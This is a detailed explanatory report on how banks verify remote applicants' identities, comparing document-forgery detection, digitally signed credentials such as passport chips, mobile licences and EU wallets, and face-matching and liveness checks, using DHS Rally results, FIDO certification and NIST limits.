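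The DFAR is also an average over whatever forgeries the tester chose. If a test uses 900 poor photocopies and 100 generated images, a system that catches every photocopy and misses every generated image scores 0.1 and passes. NIST requires providers to test every type of evidence they accept, under conditions like those in real use, but it doesn't set the mix of forgeries for this test. It recommends but doesn't require that independent laboratories test the software periodically. Providers must publish their results, so a buyer can read them before signing a contract and ask which forgeries were used.

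### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The best independent figures come from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the DHS Science and Technology Directorate ran at its Maryland Test Facility. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Remote Identity Validation Rally* lists the Transportation Security Administration, NIST and Homeland Security Investigations' forensic laboratory as partners. The Rally had separate tracks for matching a selfie to a document, validating documents and detecting live faces. Vendors took part under code names and could identify themselves afterwards.

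For each measure, the department set a threshold that an effective system should reach, and a stricter goal. In the document track, the testers photographed genuine state IDs and fakes with several models of smartphone and ran the images through seven systems. The investigations laboratory helped supply the fakes, which private testers struggle to get legally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes the IDs as coming from Maryland and California, but Microblink (2026), one of the vendors, reports more than 2,000 genuine cards from 23 states and Washington, DC.

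Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes to meet the threshold, and four refused too many genuine cards. One refused more than 97 percent of the genuine cards and still accepted more than 10 percent of the fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a real licence. Another accepted just under 5.7 percent of the fakes but was the only one to miss the threshold for system errors, meaning cases that the software failed to process. NIST's definitions count only documents that the software did process, so a product that fails on difficult cards could look better than it is. A buyer should therefore ask for the system error rate as well.

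Two vendors did well enough to reveal their names, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their figures. Microblink was the only one to meet the goal for false acceptance. It accepted 0.88 percent of the fakes and refused 3.15 percent of genuine cards. Incode refused 0.6 percent of genuine cards but accepted 13.79 percent of the fakes. Microblink puts the Rally's threshold at 10 percent, the same as NIST's limit. On these cards, one product in seven met both of NIST's limits.

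With Microblink's error rates, the bank would accept about one forgery and refuse about 312 honest people among its 10,000 applicants. With Incode's, it would accept 14 forgeries and refuse 59 honest people. Choosing Microblink means refusing roughly 20 more honest applicants for each additional forgery stopped. A bank that lets new customers send large transfers may find that worthwhile. A benefits agency might not, unless it has enough staff to help the people it wrongly turns away.

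These numbers measure how well products catch fake cards, and they are weak evidence of how well products catch generated images. The fakes appear to have been physical documents. Microblink reports that the testers validated all the materials with multispectral authentication tools, which examine a card under several kinds of light. Incode writes on its blog that the track included "synthetic and tampered documents", but doesn't say whether any came from an image generator. A system could be good at spotting the wrong plastic or a poor hologram and still miss an image that was never a card. The department's planned tests with AI-generated IDs should fill part of this gap. Document checks look like the weak part of remote proofing. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, the Rally's liveness results were better than its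 document results, and its face-matching results were much better still.

### Tests closer to generated documents

An academic competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) tested detection of presentation attacks on ID cards. Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving (gradually)* reports that 20 teams submitted 74 models. Das and colleagues explain that the organisers ranked the models by how many genuine cards they refused when set to accept 10, 5 or 1 percent of the fakes, with most weight on the strictest setting. The results also include each winner's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system accepts fakes as often as it refuses genuine cards. A system whose equal error rate is above 10 percent can't meet both of NIST's limits at any setting, because making it stricter about fakes also makes it refuse more genuine cards.

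In one track of the competition, all the teams trained on the same artificial set of ID cards, and the winner's equal error rate was 11.34 percent. In the other, teams could add private data, and Incode won with 6.36 percent. Access to real documents seems to matter a lot, and privacy law makes them scarce. This favours large vendors that already process millions of IDs, and a bank building its own detector from public data would probably do worse than the winners.

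Das and colleagues ran a test closer to the threat from generative AI. They reconstructed ID templates from public references, used generative editing to fill in new names and faces, put the results on 140 plastic cards, and photographed each card with four devices. They then gave these 560 images and 136 photos of genuine documents to nine publicly available models. Four were general-purpose AI models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and five were specialised detectors or image models. The templates were new to all nine models.

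At their default settings, the nine models accepted between 24 and 37 percent of the fakes. GPT-5 had the lowest equal error rate, 13.77 percent, so none of the nine could have met both of NIST's limits. When set to accept no more than 10 percent of the fakes, GPT-5 refused 26 percent of the genuine documents. The specialised detectors did worse. EdgeDoc had been competitive in the 2025 DeepID Challenge, a contest for spotting digital manipulation, but here its equal error rate was 47 percent, little better than guessing.

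These results show that detectors trained on one kind of forgery can fail badly on another. They don't show that commercial products fail on generated documents. Das and colleagues call the experiment a stress test because none of the nine was a commercial document checker, newer general-purpose models have since appeared, and the photos of any one card are not independent of each other. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) also found that leading forgery detectors struggled to pick out the digitally manipulated cards in *FantasyID*, a set of invented ID cards with real people's faces that they printed and photographed to imitate a bank's sign-up process.

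Das and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini rejected none of the 136 genuine documents but accepted 37 percent of the fakes. Buyers learn very little from a vendor that quotes only one error rate, since a system that accepted every document would also never reject an honest applicant.

### Certification

The FIDO Alliance's certification programme for document-checking software has two tests, run by laboratories that FIDO has accredited. In the *digital* test, the laboratory gives the software image files, including images of fraudulent documents. These can include complete digital fabrications made from online templates, which are close to what OnlyFake sold, so a bank worried about generated images should ask for this test. In the *physical* test, volunteers photograph their own genuine documents. FIDO left out physically altered documents because of legal doubts about obtaining them.

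However, the certificate covers only automated checks, and only on the document types that the vendor chose to submit. If a vendor sends difficult cases to human reviewers, the result doesn't include their accuracy. FIDO excludes documents with too few security features for software to check through a phone, which may include some that a bank accepts from customers who have no better document. Certification also doesn't test document liveness. An unedited scan of a genuine licence counts as genuine in the digital test, so a certified product might accept a stolen photo of Ana's real licence. Injection attacks fall under separate FIDO requirements for face verification.

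FIDO's certificate covers fabricated image files, and the Rally covered what appear to be physical fakes photographed by phone, so the two complement each other. A bank can't learn from either how often a generated licence on a screen would pass its presence check, or how often its record lookup would stop a forger who had passed that check. Das and colleagues found no public dataset that combines physical fakes, digital edits and fully generated documents, so a bank will probably have to get these figures from its vendor. It should ask for separate false acceptance rates for generated images on a screen, on paper, on plastic and as a file, broken down by the types of document its own customers use. If a vendor can supply only a single combined rate, the bank can't tell whether the product detects generated documents at all.

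## Accepting digitally signed credentials instead of document photos

Software that inspects a photographed licence estimates how likely the card is to be genuine, and NIST tolerates one wrong answer in ten, whereas checking a digital signature gives a yes or a no. An image generator can copy a driver's licence's appearance but can't produce the issuer's signature, which requires a secret key that only the issuer holds. If Ana's bank accepts the mobile licence on her phone instead of a photo of her plastic card, better image generators no longer help a forger at this step. The remaining fraud depends mostly on how the credential got onto the phone and who is holding the phone now.

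### What a signature proves

An issuer, such as Ana's state, keeps a private key secret and gives out a public key. To sign Ana's data, the state reduces the data to a short code called a hash and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If a forger changes one letter of her name or one pixel of her portrait, the hash changes and the check fails.

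The verifier also has to know whose public key it is using. Anyone can make a pair of keys, sign an invented licence and supply the matching public key, and a provider that checks only the signature will accept the forgery. The state's key therefore comes with a certificate, a signed statement of who owns it. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to a key it already trusts, known as the root or trust anchor.

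A copied file carries the same valid signature as the original, so a signature doesn't stop copying. To detect copies, the chip or phone can hold its own private key, which never leaves the device. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it with that key. Someone who has only copied Ana's data doesn't have the key, so they can't sign the number.

### Reading a passport chip

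Passport chips follow specifications from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Ana photographs the printed page, then holds the passport against her phone, which reads the chip by short-range radio. The app unlocks the chip with the passport number, birth date and expiry date from the photo. Requiring these details stops a stranger from reading a passport through a bag.

A passport's chip sends the applicant's details, portrait and a signed list with a hash of each block of data. The provider recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the issuing country's root certificate. It should do this on its own server, because the applicant controls the phone. Governments share their root certificates directly and through ICAO's directory, but not every country takes part. If a provider has no trustworthy root certificate for a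 country, it can't confirm that country's passports this way.

Many chips can also sign a random number to show they are originals, but countries may leave this feature out. Without it, anyone who has read Ana's chip, such as a hotel or another bank, holds data that would pass the signature check.

The signature also covers the portrait, so a forger can't put the cheat's own face next to Ana's details.

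### Presenting a mobile driver's licence

ISO/IEC 18013-5 describes how to show a mobile licence in person, and ISO/IEC 18013-7 extends it to the internet. In both cases the state signs a *mobile security object*, which contains a hash of each item on the licence, the object's validity dates, and a public key that belongs to Ana's phone. The signature can be traced to the state's root certificate. American motor vehicle administrators distribute a list of these root certificates, so a bank doesn't have to collect them from each state.

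In a shop, Ana would show a code or tap a reader, and her phone would send the data over a short-range connection. Online, the bank sends her wallet a request that lists the items it wants and includes a fresh random number. The wallet shows her the request, and she approves it and unlocks the licence with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. Her phone then sends the requested items, the security object and a new signature made with its own key.

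The bank hashes the items and compares the hashes with those in the security object. It checks the state's signature and the certificate chain above it, then checks the phone's signature against the public key in the security object. A licence copied to another phone fails because that phone has the wrong key, and a recording of an earlier presentation fails because it has the wrong random number.

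Ana can send some items without the others, which engineers call *selective disclosure*. For each item she withholds, the bank receives a hash of the item and a random value that stays on her phone. If the hash covered only her birth date, the bank could hash every possible date until one matched.

### Presenting from an EU wallet

The European Union's Digital Identity Wallet is an app that a member state provides or recognises under eIDAS. It mainly holds *person identification data*, such as a name and date of birth, signed by an issuer the state appoints. The data may come in the mobile licence's format or in a web format that, like the licence's, uses hashes with hidden random values. The verifier finds the issuer's certificate through official lists of approved issuers. The holder proves control of the credential with a private key in protected hardware, either in the phone or on a secure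 server that the phone unlocks.

When a customer uses a digital wallet instead of a passport, the bank has to identify itself too. Organisations that want data from wallets must register, and the wallet checks the bank's certificate before showing the user the bank's request. This should make it harder for a fake bank to collect real identities.

### How NIST treats signed evidence

A provider that relies on a single SUPERIOR piece for IAL2 must verify the issuer's signature and the whole chain back to a trust anchor. NIST then lets the provider rely on the signed details instead of checking them against an outside record. This helps honest people whose credit files are thin or wrong, but it removes a check against current information. The provider must still check death records, and it needs another source for any core attribute missing from the credential, such as an address, which passport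 chips normally don't contain.

In the Digital Evidence Pathway, the PIN or fingerprint that unlocks a wallet is a "local activation factor". Mobile licences, EU wallets and government smart cards with a PIN all support this.

An ePassport doesn't prove that the applicant is its owner, because anyone can unlock its chip with the details printed on the page. Mailing the applicant a code is rarely an option, since a passport seldom supplies an address. In practice, the provider has to compare a remote applicant's face with the passport photo, using an algorithm or a trained employee. The provider is therefore still exposed to forged faces, even though reading the chip solves the problem of forged documents.

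### When the wrong person has the phone

The bank can confirm that someone unlocked Ana's wallet, but not who did. The signatures would still be valid if her husband unlocked it with her PIN, or with his own fingerprint after she had added it to her phone. They would also be valid if a thief who had seen her type the PIN stole the phone and used it before she reported the theft.

They are also valid when Ana cooperates, whether willingly, under threat or because someone has deceived her. A fraudster could trick her into approving a request from the fraudster's own application, and her real licence would then be used to open the fraudster's account. The wallet shows who is asking, which reduces this risk if she reads the screen and recognises the name. NIST requires providers to train the agents who attend proofing sessions to spot coercion, manipulation and social engineering, but no one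 attends a fully automated session.

Signed credentials should still make fraud harder to repeat. A forger with a good template can make a thousand images, whereas someone who steals phones or recruits their owners needs a new person each time. Accepting digital wallets therefore helps a bank a lot against lone forgers but much less against money mules.

### Weak checks at issuance

The signature shows that an issuer vouched for the data, but not how carefully the issuer checked the person. For SUPERIOR evidence, NIST requires the issuer to have dealt with the person in an attended process, but allows the credential to reach the phone through "a protected remote provisioning process". The requirement doesn't specify how the issuer should confirm who is holding the phone.

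If a state sets up mobile licences by asking for a photo of the plastic card and a selfie, it is running the same check that Ana's bank wanted to avoid. The state can do it better than the bank, because it can compare the selfie with its own photo of Ana and knows which cards it has cancelled. But an impostor who gets through receives a genuine credential that works at every bank that accepts mobile licences, and each bank has less reason to be suspicious of it than of a photo.

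Europe has a similar problem. According to the vendor-run tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, Italians activate their wallet with the national electronic ID card or with SPID, a login scheme with 41.5 million registered users. Private companies issue SPID logins, and some have checked applicants remotely. If a company gave a login to an impostor, the impostor could use it to activate a wallet in someone else's name.

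A bank can't tell from the data it receives how a state put a mobile licence on a phone. It can ask its provider, since NIST requires providers to document why each type of evidence meets the strength they assign to it. A provider that treats every state's mobile licence as SUPERIOR should be able to explain how each state issues it to the phone. The date the issuer signed the credential is a weak clue. A licence that reached the phone an hour ago deserves more suspicion than one that has been there a year, but wallets refresh their credentials, which can reset the date.

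### Revocation and trust lists

A signature stays valid after the facts change. If Ana reports her phone stolen, her licence data will still pass until the credential expires, unless the bank checks whether the state has revoked it. NIST's examples of SUPERIOR evidence include a revocation check only "if available". Some issuers avoid the problem by signing mobile credentials for short periods and renewing them automatically. Passports last for years, and a bank often has no access to records of lost ones, so the chip of a stolen passport may keep passing, leaving the face comparison to stop the thief.

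Signed credentials also depend on secure signing keys and up-to-date lists of root certificates. A criminal who obtained an issuer's signing key could make credentials that pass everywhere. Withdrawing that key's certificate would stop the forgeries, but it would also disable the genuine credentials signed with the key. If a provider's list of roots is out of date, the provider may refuse honest people because their country has changed its certificate. A provider should be able to say who maintains its list and how quickly it acts on a warning.

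### The forger can choose the photo

Very few banks can accept only signed credentials, because some customers have no chip document and others have phones too old to read one. As long as a bank also accepts document photos, a forger can claim to have no signed credential and submit a forged photo instead.

In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants and document software at NIST's limits, suppose 40 percent of the honest applicants switch to signed credentials that always work.

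| | Everyone photographs a card | 40% of honest applicants use a signed credential |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Forgeries refused | 90 | 90 |
| Honest people refused | 990 | 594 |
| Share of refusals that involve a forgery | 8% | 13% |

The bank refuses 396 fewer honest people, but just as many forgeries get through. The bank reduces fraud only if it uses the savings to examine the remaining photos more closely, or limits what customers who enrolled with a photo can do. Providers that claim to follow the standard must do something like this, because NIST requires them to design their proofing options to offer "comparable assurance in aggregate".

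A bank could also ask applicants for a signed credential whenever their state or country issues one, and treat a refusal as a reason for further checks. This would make submitting document photos less attractive to forgers. It would also cast suspicion on people who have an old phone or dislike digital wallets, so the bank should offer them a way to prove their identity that doesn't require a new phone, such as an appointment with staff.

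### Who can use one in late 2026

The United States has no national deadline for mobile licences. Each state decides whether to issue them, and more than a dozen did by the end of 2025, so a national bank will meet applicants from states that issue them and from states that don't. Login.gov and airport security checkpoints accept mobile licences from participating states. A bank that operates in one state should check how many of its own customers have a mobile licence, since a national count is of little use to it.

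Every EU member state must offer at least one digital identity wallet within 24 months of the rules that implement the scheme, the first of which took effect on 24 December 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority, RIA. The deadline is therefore 24 December 2026, and nearly every country will miss it. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported on 16 September that only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet.

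Sources differ on which three. The day before, Euronews' *EU Digital Identity Wallet* (2026) named Italy, France and Finland as the leaders. The vendor's tracker, updated on 26 October, also counted three wallets in production, but one was Denmark's, which it described as lacking full EU wallet functions. Of the 37 jurisdictions it covers, ten of them outside the EU, it listed eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones.

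Sources disagree partly over what counts as a launch. Richard Esplin of Dock Labs, a digital identity firm, predicted this in December 2025, telling Biometric Update that "'availability' will not mean the same thing everywhere". An app that people can install may still lack certification, and the European Commission is still working on the requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The article cites Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, as saying that practically no country would be on time. The safest conclusion is that a few states have working wallets and none has clearly met the deadline in full.

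Romania has launched its digital ID wallet, ROWallet, according to Liang (2026), *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*. Germany's wallet, d-you, should open on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners, and opening a bank account will be one of its first uses (Hesse, 2026, *EUDI-Wallet wird d-you*). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, counts 170 companies preparing for it (*Am 2. Januar kommt in Deutschland „d-you“*, 2026).

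Wallets also have to work with other countries' systems. In interoperability tests that Biometric Update reported in 2026, 74 percent of 570 tests between participants succeeded, but only 44 percent of 101 tests against the EU's reference software did. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part with wallet-enabled apps. A bank that accepts foreign wallets in 2027 can expect many failures unrelated to fraud.

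Companies will have to accept wallets before most people carry one. Heute's *EU-Ausweis und Brieftasche am Handy kommen 2027* (2026) reports that many, including banks, must do so by the end of 2027. Using a wallet remains voluntary. Germans have had an electronic identity card for years and have used it less than politicians hoped, so an official launch is a poor guide to how many applicants will use a wallet.

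### What the verifier gets to see

Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). The wallet's designers can reply that it reveals less than a photo of an identity card, which shows everything printed on the card. For example, someone buying alcohol can prove that they are over 18 without giving a name or address. Users must also approve each request.

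Critics doubt these protections will hold in practice. *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026), from the German digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, describes a parliamentary hearing on 6 October about Germany's wallet law. Several experts feared that companies would ask for more data than they need, because wallet data are unusually reliable and therefore valuable. Bianca Kastl, who works on digital public health, predicted a repeat of cookie banners, with people approving excessive requests just to get on with what they were doing.

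Selective disclosure is a weak answer to that objection. It lets users withhold individual details, but a user who needs the service will usually send whatever it demands. Registration is a stronger protection if the authorities check what each company says it needs and the wallet blocks or flags requests for anything more. The experts at the hearing wanted clearer rules and tighter supervision on this point.

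Two websites that receive only "over 18" may still see the same signature and phone key, so they can compare records and tell that it was the same person. Issuers can prevent this by giving each wallet a batch of credentials with different keys, each to be used once. This doesn't protect users from an issuer that works with the websites, because the issuer knows which credentials it gave to whom. Also, if a bank asks the state whether Ana's licence has been revoked each time she presents it, the state learns where she uses it. A published list of revoked credentials avoids this, but the list may be hours old.

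Most of this matters less when Ana opens a bank account, since the law already requires the bank to know her name, birth date, address and an identification number, but her portrait is an exception. EU rules let member states decide whether wallets can pass on the official photo, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie reports that the German government's bill allows it. Two experts, from the digital rights group epicenter.works and the federation of German consumer organisations, asked for a law that requires the user's explicit consent each time the photo is shared.

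A bank would also need the photo to tell whether Ana or her husband is holding the phone. Without it, the bank has a genuine credential and a correct PIN, which is enough for IAL2. With it, the bank can compare the signed portrait with the face in front of the camera, which is useful only if that face is live. The comparison also means collecting biometric data that many customers would rather not give, so it makes sense to ask for the photo only when the account can move a lot of money.

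## Checking that the applicant is live and matches the document

The bank has to check that the person holding the phone is the one in Ana's portrait, whether the portrait came from a signed credential or from a photo of her plastic card. Face comparison tests whether the face in the selfie belongs to the person on the document, and a liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. The bank needs both checks because a thief who holds up a photo of Ana would pass the face comparison, and a thief who shows his own face would pass the liveness check.

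Detecting forged media is mostly up to the liveness check. A face generated from Ana's photos is meant to look like her, so a better fake matches the portrait on her document more closely, and a more accurate face matcher doesn't help detect it.

### Comparing two faces

The software finds the face in each image, crops it and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. It then scores how similar the two templates are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when images of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two images of the same person fall below it, perhaps because the licence photo is nine years old. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

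The document is often the harder of the two images to use. Biometric Update reports that 55 percent of the errors in the earlier DHS demonstration arose while the software was extracting the face from the document. A passport chip or mobile licence avoids that step by supplying the portrait as a digital file. Under FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules for its face verification certificate, a product at the stricter of the two certification levels may wrongly reject up to 7 percent of people when it works from a photographed portrait, but only 5 percent when the portrait arrives electronically.

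A provider can also search its existing subscribers for the applicant's face, to find people who have already enrolled under another name. This can catch forgers who put their own picture on other people's licences. NIST allows such searches after a privacy assessment. It limits false hits to 1 in 1,000 searches, and requires a person to review a hit before the provider turns anyone away, since the two applicants may be twins. The search can't catch a forger's first account, but it helps against someone who submits hundreds of forged licences.

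### Passive and active liveness checks

Like the presence checks for documents, liveness checks are either passive or active. An active check asks the user for an action, such as blinking or moving their head (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). The check can also set a challenge that changes each time, so that an old recording contains the wrong response. The FIDO Alliance's examples are projecting coloured lights onto the face in a random order and asking for a phrase that the user hasn't heard in advance.

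A liveness check labeled "active" doesn't necessarily require customers to perform gestures. Identy.io entered the active category of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a 2025 DHS test, but its product asks for no gestures, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The Rally's active category covered the whole capture session with real users, while the passive category ran software on images that the testers had already collected. NIST accepts both active and passive systems if they meet its limit on successful attacks.

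### The error rates and NIST's limits

Suppose a laboratory tests a system on 1,000 genuine applicants (whom testers call "bona fide"), 100,000 pairings of different people, and 500 attacks in which a tester shows the camera a photo, screen or mask of somebody else.

| Error rate | What it measures | Result in the example | NIST limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Pairings of different people that the matcher accepts | 10 of 100,000 (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 10,000 |
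| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Genuine applicants whose face the matcher fails to match to their own portrait | 10 of 1,000 (1 in 100) | 1 in 100 |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Attacks that the liveness check classifies as genuine | 50 of 500 (10%) | None |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine applicants that the liveness check classifies as attacks | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | None |
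| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Attacks that get past the matcher and the liveness check together | 20 of 500 (4%) | Below 7% |

In this example, 50 attacks get past the liveness check, but the matcher rejects 30 of them because the likeness is poor. The system meets NIST's limit of 7 percent even though its liveness check misses one attack in ten. Measuring the two together makes sense because an attacker has to pass both, but this system passes partly because the attackers' likenesses were poor. If all 50 fakes had looked enough like their victims, the IAPAR would have been 10 percent, and the same software would have failed. Generative AI makes good likenesses easier to produce, so a buyer should ask for the APCER as well.

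NIST also sets no limit on the BPCER. Its 1 in 100 limit covers only the matcher's mistakes, so a provider could refuse a third of its honest applicants at the liveness check and still meet every figure in the table. NIST requires periodic independent tests and an assessment in conditions close to real use. The provider must publish its results, but it may publish only a summary, which can omit the BPCER as long as it shows performance against NIST's limits and across demographic groups.

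### The Rally's selfie track

Sixteen vendors entered the part of the Rally that matched selfies to documents. The testers used three smartphone models and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met all the stricter goals.

The best products match faces very accurately. Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, about 1 in 300,000, which is a thirtieth of the rate NIST allows. But three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine volunteers to their own documents. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, said some systems' high failure rates might come from their configuration or from trouble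 processing the images.

Those false match rates come mostly from comparing people at random, and random impostors are easy to reject because, for example, a young woman's face will rarely match an old man's licence. When the testers compared demographically similar people, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the five vendors that met every goal, had 50 false matches in 250,000 of these harder comparisons, or 1 in 5,000. Only Paravision had a rate below 1 in 10,000.

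At NIST's limit, an 11-fold increase would mean accepting about one similar-looking stranger in 900. A thief with one stolen wallet would still be unlikely to pass, but a gang that can choose among thousands of stolen identities would have a better chance, and a brother or sister would presumably do better still. A bank should therefore ask vendors for the false match rate against similar-looking impostors.

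### The Rally's liveness track

The liveness results were much worse. The testers ran 18 systems, six active and 12 passive, on 645 volunteers and three classes of attack. Paravision (2026) describes class A as printouts and screen replays, class B as masks and cut-out photos, and class C as more expensive methods that use specialised hardware.

Biometric Update reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the Rally's threshold of wrongly refusing no more than 5 percent of genuine users, but only one met the threshold for attacks. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 percent of attacks, refused about 0.5 percent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. The next-best passive system accepted eight times as many attacks, roughly one in seven.

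The active systems did better against attacks, and half of them met the threshold. Identy.io's system stopped every attack in all three classes but refused 6 percent of genuine users. The company says it refused 3.4 percent on Android phones and a higher share on iPhones. Idemia Public Security had the only active system that met every threshold, accepting 3.3 percent of attacks and refusing 4.8 percent of genuine users.

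Many vendors had probably tuned their passive products to avoid annoying customers, since most of the products rarely refused genuine users but nearly all did badly at detecting attacks. Paravision's result suggests that the weakness isn't inherent in passive checks. Software that stops expensive attacks may still miss cheap ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every class C attack but still missed the threshold. Some simpler attacks must therefore have got through.

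### What a laboratory pass covers

Most vendors can cite a laboratory test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks and reporting the results. NIST requires tests to follow the 2023 edition. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so a "pass" means the product met a limit that the laboratory or a certification scheme chose.

FIDO's certificate is a good example because FIDO publishes its rules. A laboratory imitates 15 people using six simpler types of attack and eight harder ones. The product may accept at most 7 percent of attempts with any one type and must accept fewer than 4 percent overall. The FIDO Alliance lists iProov's product with an attack acceptance rate (IAPAR) of zero and a false rejection rate of 0.14 percent. It lists Candour's with an IAPAR of 1.76 percent and a false rejection rate of 4.40 percent. Both companies hold certificates at the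 lower level, valid until January 2028.

A pass like this is worth having because it shows that an independent tester attacked the product with a range of methods and few attempts worked. However, the types of attack are fixed at the time of the test. A certificate that runs until 2028 doesn't cover a mask material or a kind of generated video that appeared in 2027, unless someone retests the product.

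The number of attempts is also limited. If a laboratory tries one type of mask 150 times and never succeeds, the usual rule of thumb is that the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 150, or 2 percent. Face matching tests have the same problem. FIDO's lower level uses 25 people, who make only 300 different pairs, far too few to demonstrate a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The laboratory checks for 1 in 100, and the vendor supplies its own data to support the stricter figure. A FIDO certificate at that level is therefore weak evidence that a product meets NIST's false match limit.

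A test of presentation attacks does not cover injection attacks. FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections against them and the laboratory to check that documentation, but CEN/TS 18099, the European specification that ETSI relies on, provides a test.

Laboratory tests can also understate how often a product refuses genuine users. Identy.io reports that its technology accepted no attacks and refused no genuine users in earlier laboratory tests, which it equates with the Rally's classes A and B. In the Rally, it again accepted no attacks but refused 6 percent of genuine users. The software may have changed between the tests, but volunteers using ordinary phones probably explain much of the difference.

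### Who gets refused

Howard and colleagues measured how much conditions matter. They photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems, all of which their vendors had set to refuse about 1 percent of genuine users. The researchers counted how many systems refused fewer than 3 percent on every phone:

- In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, 78 percent of the systems managed it.
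- With an app that took the picture automatically and no staff help, 44 percent did.
- In low light, 11 percent did, which is one system out of nine.

Refusal rates also depended on the phone. One system refused nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66 percent of the people using an iPhone 14 and 4 percent of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. The low-light results matter because Ana, applying from her sofa at ten in the evening, is a more typical customer than a volunteer in an office. The researchers built their automatic app with Apple's and Google's standard face detection tools, so a vendor's own capture software, which can tell the user to find a brighter room, may do better. A bank that buys only the passive check and uses its own camera screen would get results closer to these.

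People in some demographic groups are also more likely to be refused. Most systems use one threshold for everybody, but *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reviews research in which matching scores were distributed differently across groups, so a single threshold produced different error rates. NIST requires that no group's error rate be more than 25 percent worse than the whole population's. If the system fails to match 0.6 percent of everyone, it may fail to match at most 0.75 percent of any one group. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and they can't give each group its own threshold.

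Active liveness systems in the earlier DHS demonstration wrongly refused 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over, according to a 2025 summary by Biometric Update. If the two groups were equal in size, the overall rate would be 14.5 percent, and the older group's rate would be 38 percent higher than that. In the Rally, DHS again found higher error rates for older users in some active systems, according to Paravision, which has an interest in this finding because its own entry was passive. Instructions to move or to hold the phone a certain way may contribute to the gap. It isn't clear whether such a gap would break NIST's rule, because NIST's only examples are of matching errors.

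The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One product wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, another performed better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for others, and two performed equally well across groups. In the Rally's selfie track, most vendors rarely failed to extract the face from the document for any demographic group, but a couple had failure rates that varied by group.

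A product can perform equally across groups and still reject many genuine users. One that Fatima and colleagues classed as equitable had a false rejection rate of 10.5 percent, plus or minus 4.5 points, so one group could have had a rate of 6 percent and another 15 percent without counting as different. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that another product in the same study rejected more than half of genuine users. SAIC, which runs the laboratory behind Howard's study, reports in *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) that the median product accepted only 85 percent of genuine users. These products also checked documents, so the face check may not have caused every rejection.

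Few tests are big enough to check NIST's 25 percent rule. In a group of 1,000 people, a rate of 0.6 percent means six errors, and a rate of 0.75 percent means seven or eight. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. FIDO's optional demographic test recruits 245 people, and some groups may have only about 50 members, so it instead requires that fewer than 6 percent of the people in each age, gender and skin-tone group be wrongly rejected. That would expose a product that wrongly rejects one in seven people with dark skin, but it couldn't show that a product meets NIST's rule. A vendor that claims to meet the rule should be able to say how many people in each group it tested.

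### Stopping attacks or letting people in

A liveness check produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the system refuses the applicant. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one passive system in the earlier DHS demonstration stopped every attack but refused too many genuine users on all three phones.

Suppose again that 10,000 people apply to Ana's bank and 100 of them show the camera a fake face like those in the Rally.

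| System in the Rally | Attacks accepted, out of 100 | Honest people refused, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | about 2 | about 50 |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | about 3 | about 475 |
| Identy.io (active) | 0 | about 594 |

Choosing Identy.io over Paravision would mean refusing about 540 more honest people to stop two more attacks. On these figures, most banks would choose Paravision. The gap would shrink if the bank's customers mostly used Android phones, and Identy.io's extra strictness would be more useful during an organised attack. As with documents, careless manual review of the refusals would let some attackers through.

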